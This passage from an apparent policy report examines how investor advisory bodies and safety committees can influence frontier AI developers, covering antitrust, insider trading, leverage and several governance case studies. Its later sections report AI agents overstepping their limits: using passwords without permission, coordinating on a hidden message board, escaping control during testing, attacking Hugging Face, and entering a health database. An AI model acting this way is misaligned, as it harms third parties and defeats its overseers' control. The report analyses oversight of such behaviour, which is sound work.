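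The CMA gives the use of contractual rights to veto proposed policies as an example of material influence. A large supplier that holds a seat without a vote adds little to the influence it already has. But if the body could block a model release and the supplier could decide the outcome of the body's vote, taking the seat might count as acquiring such influence over the developer. Powers that make the body more useful for safety are also more likely to interest a merger regulator. Giving each member one vote, and no member a veto, would reduce this risk.

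### Do developers need an antitrust exemption?

In 2026 AI developers asked for an exemption from American antitrust law so that they could coordinate on safety. Others think the developers do not need one. Whether they do depends largely on what they want to agree on.

An agreement between rivals to delay their next models by three months would be legally risky, because customers would have less choice during those months and prices might stay higher. Good intentions might not excuse the agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. A developer's lawyers could reasonably worry that a court would treat a joint pause the same way.

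Sharing information about ways around a model's safeguards, or agreeing on how to test for them, is much easier to defend under antitrust law because it need not affect prices or release dates. In 2014 the two American competition agencies said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. The members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about weaknesses in their models without an exemption. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan before they carry it out. A developer can delay its own model without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did in November.

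An advisory body to one developer mostly falls on the safer side of this line, because an investor that advises a company to wait is not making an agreement with a competitor. This is less clear if members compete with the developer or own part of a rival. Microsoft holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it heard at one company's meeting that a model would be late and told the other, the two developers could end up coordinating without meeting. An exemption limited to safety testing would not cover that exchange, and one broad enough to cover it would also let the developers raise prices together.

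### Inside information at a listed developer

Once a developer's shares trade publicly, members can make large gains or avoid large losses by trading on what they hear. Inside information is any fact not yet public that would matter to a reasonable investor. American courts judge whether an uncertain event would matter by considering both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A 20% chance that a developer will cancel its main model could therefore matter as much as the certain loss of a minor product.

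A member that agrees to keep such a fact secret and then trades on it deceives the company that trusted it, which is illegal. But a member may dispute whether a promise of secrecy also rules out trading, so the agreement should state both promises in writing. In 2004 the investor Mark Cuban owned about 6% of a search engine company, Mamma.com. Its chief executive told him in confidence about a planned share sale that would probably lower the price. Cuban sold his shares and avoided a loss of about $750,000. A judge dismissed the regulator's case because promising to keep a secret was not the same as promising not to trade. An appeals court revived the case, and in 2013 a jury cleared him.

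Under Regulation FD, a listed American developer that gives important unpublished information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it must also tell the public. It can still speak privately to people who have expressly agreed to keep the information confidential, so members of an advisory body need to sign confidentiality agreements before its first meeting. If an executive accidentally reveals such information to a member who has not signed, the company must publish it promptly, usually within a day.

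Members could also be subject to Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires directors, officers and owners of more than 10% of a class of voting shares to report their trades and hand over any profit from buying and selling within six months. If a director buys at $100 in January and sells at $130 in April, the company can recover $30 a share, even if the director had no inside information. The securities regulator has said that the title of advisory director does not settle whether someone counts as a director for this purpose, as the Third Circuit acknowledged in *Obasi*. That depends on whether the role is likely to give the person inside information. An advisory body exists to give its members such information, so they should get legal advice before trading.

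Investors who act together may also have to disclose their combined stake publicly. Anyone who gains more than 5% of a class of voting shares must normally disclose it, and people who agree to buy, hold, vote or sell together count as one owner. Suppose six funds on an advisory body each own 1% of a developer's voting shares. If they discuss a safety report and each decides separately what to do, they probably don't count as one owner. If they agree to vote against a director unless the developer delays a model, they probably have to disclose their combined 6% within five business days.

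This rule does not cover non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google could probably discuss their Class N shares in Anthropic without forming a group. An investor with votes can face consequences for applying pressure even when it acts alone. Large funds often use a shorter disclosure form open only to passive investors. In February 2025 the regulator's staff warned that a fund might no longer qualify for this form if it made its support for directors depend on a particular change. Some of the largest index fund managers briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what the warning meant.

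### A delayed release

Suppose a listed developer is worth $1 trillion. A cloud company owns 8% of it, hosts its models and sells its own competing models. Investors expect the developer's next model in April. At an advisory meeting on 3 March, the cloud company's representative learns that the model keeps using passwords it has no permission to use, and that the release will move to July. The developer plans to announce the delay on 24 March.

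The representative owes loyalty to the cloud company, whose managers would want to know the news. If she were one of the developer's directors, using the news to help the cloud company would clearly breach her duty to the developer. As an adviser she probably has no such duty, so the developer depends on its confidentiality agreement. The cloud company has no duty to the developer either, as long as it only listens. If it threatened to withhold computing unless the release went ahead in April, it would be using its position as a supplier to influence the developer's policy. A British regulator might treat the threat as evidence of material influence, and the developer's shareholders might question who controlled the company.

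The main competition law concern is the cloud company's own models. With three weeks' notice, it could withdraw a planned discount because customers would have one fewer model to switch to. American law normally requires an agreement, so hearing the news and reacting to it independently is not automatically illegal. But if the two companies regularly told each other about launches and then adjusted their prices, a court could infer an agreement. The developer would have a simpler claim that the cloud company had broken its promise of confidentiality.

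If the shares fall by 6% on the announcement, the cloud company's $80 billion stake loses $4.8 billion. The company could avoid $1.2 billion of that loss by selling a quarter of its stake on 4 March, but this would be insider trading, even if the company was unsure which way the price would move. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its own delay, and a reasonable investor would have wanted to know about the delay in advance too.

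The cloud company also could not safely buy shares in another developer that might gain customers from the delay. In 2024 an American jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at a drug company, liable for insider trading because he had used news that his employer was being taken over to buy options in a similar company. The case against him was stronger because his employer's policy forbade using its confidential information to trade other companies' securities. If the delay mattered enough to the cloud company's own results, the company might also have to stop buying back its shares until the news was public.

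Some uses of the information would be harmless. The cloud company has probably reserved servers for the April launch, and its engineers need to know the date to avoid wasting them. The hosting contract may entitle the company to the date. The developer therefore has to limit whom the engineers can tell, as well as keep the date off the advisory body's agenda. Otherwise the head of the cloud company's model business could get it from the engineers.

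### Rules for recusal, information and trading

Recusal has to start before a meeting, because a member who leaves the room after reading the papers already knows the confidential information. The body's secretariat should check the agenda against a list of each member's businesses and shareholdings, then decide who receives which papers. For the delayed model, it might divide the information as follows.

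| Information | Member that sells rival models | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| The model used passwords without permission | A summary from the secretariat | The full test results |
| The new release date | Only the engineers who prepare its servers | The date, with a ban on trading |
| Prices, customers and training methods | Nothing | Only what a listed decision requires |
| A flaw that threatens the member's own systems | An immediate warning | An immediate warning |

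The separation will never be perfect. If the rival reads that a model has failed a serious test a month before its expected launch, it can guess that the launch will be late. The developer could send the summary only after the public announcement, but by then the advice might be useless. For serious failures, it would be better to tell the rival's representative promptly and rely on an information barrier.

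Creditors' committees have used information barriers for decades. In the bankruptcy of Federated Department Stores in 1991, a court allowed an investment firm to keep trading the company's securities while one of its employees sat on the committee, provided the firm kept the employee's information from its traders. A cloud company on an advisory body would similarly need to keep the body's information from its traders and from the people who build and price its models. Its representative should not work in either business while on the body or for perhaps six months after leaving. The company should log who receives each paper and let the developer's auditors inspect the log. A small venture firm where the same three partners discuss everything could not build such a barrier and would have to stop trading instead.

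A trading ban also needs an end date. If four meetings a year each left members with inside information for five weeks, they could not trade for 20 weeks, or 38% of the year. A fund that had to return money to its own investors might refuse to join on those terms. The developer could promise to publish the information by a fixed date or confirm in writing that it no longer mattered. Members could also sell under a plan that they had set up while they had no inside information and that fixed the dates and amounts in advance. American rules generally require investors other than directors, officers and the company itself to wait 30 days before such a plan's first trade.

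Any member should be able to decline a paper before opening it. A fund that planned to sell shares the following week could then skip that discussion without giving up its seat. But the secretariat should record each refusal, because a member that regularly chose to trade rather than learn about safety failures would be of little use as an adviser.

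## What makes a developer act on the advice

The developer may ignore members even if they follow every rule on recusal and trading. It may also listen carefully and still disagree. Whether it then changes its plans depends mostly on what it would lose by refusing, and on whether the members would really impose that loss.

### From private advice to a lawsuit

Members have seven main means of influence. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, by how much each can harm a developer that refuses the advice.

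| Means | What the developer risks by refusing | What it costs the member |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Only a worse decision | Staff time |
| A duty to answer in writing | A record that a court or regulator may read later | Little |
| Publication | Its reputation with staff, customers and regulators | A lower price for its own shares, and perhaps its seat |
| Refusing consent | Breaking a contract or its own charter if it goes ahead | Its share of the cost of delay |
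| Withholding money or computing power | Late models and interrupted products | Lost sales and a damaged partnership |
| Selling the stake | A lower share price and nervous investors | A poor price and no share of later gains |
| Litigation | Damages, court orders and exposure of internal documents | Legal fees and usually the relationship |

Which members have the most leverage can change with the circumstances. If a venture firm sold $1 billion of shares in a company worth $1.4 trillion, hardly anyone would notice, but a chip maker that stopped deliveries might halt a training run. A lower share price also takes no money directly from the developer, and hurts it mainly when it wants to sell new shares or pays its staff in them.

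A developer may be more likely to act on advice if it must answer in writing, even when it is free to refuse. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. But the Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. Some of this success must come from the board publishing them, and from the crashes that preceded them. An advisory body whose letters stayed confidential would probably do worse.

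Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue to make its directors balance profit against the public benefit. They normally need to own 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic would be worth $28 billion, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. Winning such a suit is much harder than bringing one, because courts generally accept an informed and disinterested decision unless nobody of sound judgement would have made it.

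### When a threat works

A threat works if carrying it out would cost the developer more than complying, and would cost the member less than letting the matter pass:

*D* > *K* and *M* < *L*

Here *D* is what the developer loses if the member carries out the threat, and *K* is what the developer loses by complying. *M* is what the member loses by carrying out the threat, and *L* is what the member loses by doing nothing.

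Suppose a cloud company owns 8% of a developer worth $1 trillion. The developer wants to release a model with a fault that could cost its shareholders $20 billion. It estimates a 1% chance of that loss, an expected loss of $200 million. Fixing the fault first would cost $400 million, so the developer prefers to release. The cloud company's engineers estimate a 5% chance, an expected loss of $1 billion, of which the cloud company would bear $80 million.

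| What the member threatens | Cost to the developer (*D*) | Cost to the member (*M*) | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write a private letter of objection | Nothing | Almost nothing | No, because *D* is below $400 million |
| To refuse consent for three months | $600 million | $48 million | Yes |
| To withdraw its servers for three months | $2 billion | $460 million | No, because *M* is above $80 million |
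| To sell a tenth of its stake | Little directly | $160 million | No, on both counts |

The member bears 8% of any loss to the developer. Withdrawing the servers would also cost the member $300 million in profit on its own sales. The table's figure for the sale is based on $8 billion of shares and an assumed price 2% below the market.

A consent right works because it stops only the release the member objects to, whereas withdrawing servers would interrupt products nobody had complained about. In general, the more a threat would hurt the developer, the more it would hurt a member that shares in the developer's profits. A consent right is the main exception, so members should value it more than the power to cut off supplies.

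The developer also has to believe the threat. If it thinks the member will refuse consent with probability *p*, its expected loss from pressing on is *p* × $600 million, which exceeds $400 million only if *p* is above two thirds. Members who have always approved everything, as many fund committees reportedly have, would struggle to convince a developer that they are that likely to refuse.

A member might carry out one threat at a loss so that companies would believe the next. This makes more sense for a venture firm with dozens of investments than for a cloud company with one or two. But the developer can retaliate, for example by leaving the member out of its next funding round or buying more from a rival, and this adds to *M*.

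### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board gave Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, a formal role in reviewing OpenAI's models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a document for Britain's AI safety summit. The two companies established its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Reviewers considered the model's capabilities, among other things, and staff prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and reduced its risks, using adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate.

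The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product, because a product can have safeguards that the model lacks.

Agreeing on the triggers in advance was sensible because it made it harder to argue that an exciting new model needed no review. But Microsoft did not explain who sat on the board, how it voted, or what would happen if the two companies disagreed. An online forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, calls the details opaque.

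In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Kokotajlo said that the board, once it found out, did nothing to stop the wider launch.

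OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting, according to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025). Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

In 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the joint board in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the model was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her point matters for the threat condition because a company that lets a harmless breach pass makes its partner less likely to believe its threats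 over a dangerous one.

OpenAI had little leverage over Microsoft. It could have withheld its next model, but Microsoft supplied its computing power and most of its capital, so a serious quarrel would have hurt OpenAI far more than one premature test. Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023, and the chatbot sent threatening messages to some users. A commenter on the forum post says that OpenAI had also advised Microsoft to launch later.

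In these cases, the partner ignored a review and the developer urged caution, which is the reverse of what an advisory body would normally face. An investor with a seat on a safety board may want to release a model sooner than the developer does.

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets. Microsoft expected the process to change, and the public summary of the companies' new terms in October 2025 did not mention the board.

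### How Altman returned to OpenAI

Microsoft had much more effect without any committee in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him four days later. Stokel-Walker attributes his return to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. The threat condition helps to distinguish the employees' influence from the investors'.

The threat of damage came from the employees. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. If they had left, the directors would have controlled valuable models with almost nobody to improve or run them.

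Microsoft made it easier for the employees to carry out their threat. It had offered Altman a new laboratory, and the employees claimed in the letter that it had promised jobs there to everyone at OpenAI. They would have kept their colleagues, a salary and access to a lot of computing power. Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they might have continued much of the same work.

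OpenAI's employees also stood to lose money if Altman did not return. Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and it was unlikely to pay that much for a company without him. Investors therefore gave the staff a reason to want him back, as well as another place to work if he did not return.

The staff seem to have mattered more than Microsoft, because Microsoft's offer would have been worth little if only Altman and a few friends had accepted it. Without the offer, though, the staff would probably have left more slowly and in smaller numbers, for several different companies. Microsoft could have cut off OpenAI's computing power on its own, but that would have damaged the products it had built on GPT-4.

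The directors did get two concessions from Altman, who returned without a board seat at first and accepted an independent review. Stokel-Walker notes that the review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust and not on concerns about AI safety, so investors probably did not overrule a safety decision. But the episode does show that a partner with no vote can help overturn the decision of a board with full legal authority, provided the staff want the same thing.

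A member that wanted OpenAI to delay a model could not count on the same support. Some researchers would welcome a delay, but employees about to sell shares might not.

### ASML's seat at Mistral

In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral. ASML received about 11% of the company and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which went to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen. ASML said the committee advises Mistral on its future strategy and technology.

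Mistral's committee is close in form to a standing advisory body, though Mistral's models have generally been less capable than the best American ones. French law lets a company like Mistral give such a committee almost any powers. French start-ups often require a committee's approval for budgets or large contracts, but ASML announced only an advisory role.

ASML's influence probably depends more on money than on the seat. It provided about three quarters of that funding round, so Mistral had good reason to keep ASML satisfied before the next one. ASML also planned to use Mistral's models in its own products and research, and could threaten to stop. But it could not cut off Mistral's computing power, because it sells its machines to chip manufacturers, not AI developers.

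There seems to be no public example of ASML asking for something that Mistral resisted, so the arrangement is evidence that a developer will give a large investor an advisory seat, but not that the developer will follow advice it dislikes. A finance chief is a good choice for protecting ASML's €1.3 billion investment, but an odd one for spotting dangerous models.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, and Google agreed. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a signed agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, which is a much stronger formal power than giving advice.

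Google never published the names of the board's members. Journalists later reported that the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. By the end of that year Musk had helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended those talks in 2021 and planned to have DeepMind's work overseen by a board made up mostly of Google's own senior executives.

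The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse Google's money. Afterwards Google owned the whole company, and the founders' main threat was to resign. Resigning would have hurt Google, but the founders would have lost their laboratory, their colleagues and the computing power that had made the sale attractive. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg stayed. Google also had little reason to hurry, because there was no immediate decision for a board that would take control only once general intelligence existed.

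A better agreement would have named the first members, fixed their meeting dates and set out what DeepMind could do if Google failed to convene the board. For example, Google might have had to pay for an outside trustee to appoint the members after six months. The founders could have enforced these terms without resigning, though the terms would not have improved the board's judgment.

### Money and computing power at Anthropic

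Anthropic's backers have invested heavily, but each has little power to pressure the company by withholding more money. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it payable only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Catenaa reports that Amazon had already invested $13 billion, which would leave about $20 billion to come. It also reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, committed up to $40 billion, contingent on performance milestones. Both investment sites published these figures before Anthropic's filing became public, so the amounts are somewhat uncertain.

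By the time it went public, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash. Losing Amazon's $20 billion would cost it the equivalent of 15% of that, and other investors would probably replace the money. Neither Google, with its 15% cap, nor Amazon, even if it converted all its notes, could become Anthropic's sole backer.

Computing power is harder to replace than money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, traces Anthropic's purchases through its suppliers' filings and press reports. The two largest agreements are with Google, reportedly for up to a million of its chips, and with Amazon, reportedly worth nearly $100 billion. SpaceX's prospectus records a smaller agreement, which either side can cancel, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If one of these suppliers withdrew, Anthropic could easily afford another, but the new supplier might have no spare chips for months.

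The suppliers would suffer as well. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in sales. PitchBook (2026) observed in the spring that Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest commercial counterparties, so if either reduced its commitment, it would hurt Anthropic's revenue and unsettle its ownership. Its own results would also suffer. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune. At Anthropic's listing valuation, a quarrel that lowered Anthropic's share price by 5% would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $10 billion.

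None of the publicly known milestones in these terms appears to concern safety. Performance milestones in a deal like this would usually depend on revenue or on how much computing the developer uses, and delaying a model can set back both. Suppose a developer will receive $10 billion when its sales reach a target, and a delay would postpone this payment by three months. At 5% interest, the later payment costs the developer $125 million. If the delay would otherwise cost $400 million, *K* rises to $525 million, which makes the members' advice about 30% more expensive to follow.

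Long computing commitments have a similar effect. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic must pay most of this even if it postpones a training run. It can use the machines to serve customers or study safety, so a six-week delay wastes much less than $8 billion. But if chips sit idle, executives will still feel some pressure to start the run.

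OpenAI's restructuring is a clearer case of investors using money as leverage. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $30 billion but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, and the two companies bargained over it for months. The settlement gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%, rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Both investors had the kind of influence that an advisory body would want, but the main terms they obtained were commercial.

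An investor could use the same method for safety. Its contract could make each payment due only after an independent evaluator had received the full test results for the developer's latest model. The investor would then not have to start a quarrel by stopping a payment if the results didn't arrive. This would work best on a young developer, because one with $131 billion in the bank could refuse the condition.

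### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a Safety and Security Committee with stronger powers than any investor is likely to get. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025 confirms that the committee can require changes to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the foundation and the company was to give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

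Several of the terms deal with problems that an investor body would face:

- On safety and security, the company's directors and the committee must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives the information that the company regularly shares with its board, plus anything further it shares with them on AI safety.
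- The company must provide the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.
- The foundation must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The rule on financial interests changes the threat condition. The foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth well over $100 billion, so it could lose a great deal of money if a model is delayed. The committee has to leave that loss out of *M* and count harm to people outside the company in *L*. An investor's representative usually has to answer to an employer, so could not easily do either.

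People can still find it hard to ignore money, especially if they also serve the company. When OpenAI restructured, Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported uncertainty about how much the foundation's and company's boards would overlap. Delaware's terms, published in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the chair, was the only one for most of that year. Paul Christiano became the second in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

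The best evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were involved or why. OpenAI may have complied readily because the committee could have halted the releases anyway. It may also have complied because short delays did it little harm.

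The committee's record in the incidents of 2026 is much less clear. Not For Private Gain lists several chances to act before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later, and the attack began the following weekend.

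It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events. Its authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could presumably have asked OpenAI to stop the tests. However, a committee can easily notice a release because somebody has to ask for approval, but it would not automatically hear about a test that runs over a weekend. To intervene in time, the committee would have needed a rule that certain warning signs be reported to it within, say, 24 hours.

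The committee also seems short of staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time. OpenAI has said they are overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. A few directors working part-time could hardly check that much evidence, so they probably rely on the company's summary.

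OpenAI made two more release decisions that autumn. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that its Astra model's cyber capability was critical, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) called significantly stronger protections. Later that month it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

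If OpenAI's own staff stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, the committee may never have needed to, or the staff may have acted partly because they expected the committee to block the release. A power to block releases can work without being used, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge. OpenAI could make this easier by publishing how often the committee asks for changes and what happens next, even if it leaves out the technical details.

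### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California also used the last means on the list by suing both OpenAI's commercial company and the foundation that is supposed to oversee it.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. It also alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that they are not 80 confirmed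 cyberattacks.

The state is suing under a law against unfair and misleading business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers many people. It wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. Other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum, but OpenAI probably has more to fear from an order restricting its tests.

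OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

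Part of the dispute is about information. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. Pusateri says OpenAI has dealt constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. If the state's account is right, it should worry anyone hoping to rely on a contractual right to information. The attorney general had legal powers to demand documents, and the 2025 memorandum also entitled his office to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior staff. An investor would have less authority and more to lose from a public quarrel.

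Litigation is also slow. The attack took place in July, the subpoena that Pusateri first answered publicly came in October, and the state sued in November. By then, OpenAI had already paused some training, strengthened controls and shelved a model. The prospect of legal trouble may have contributed to those decisions, but so may embarrassment over the attack and fear of another one.

People with no shares in a developer and no contract with it can also sue. Four days before California sued, four nonprofit organisations filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The complaint lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits seek court orders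 rather than damages.

Lawsuits by outsiders could make an advisory body more effective even if none of its members ever sued. In the example of the faulty model, an accident would cost shareholders $20 billion. If the courts also made the developer pay $100 billion to the people it harmed, the cloud company's expected loss would rise from $80 million to $480 million. That is slightly more than the $460 million it would cost the company to withdraw its servers, so the developer would have to take a threat to withdraw them seriously. But the developer would have good reason to take the advice before anyone threatened it, because even by its own estimate of a 1% chance of an accident, it would expect to lose $1.2 billion by releasing the model, three times the cost of fixing it.
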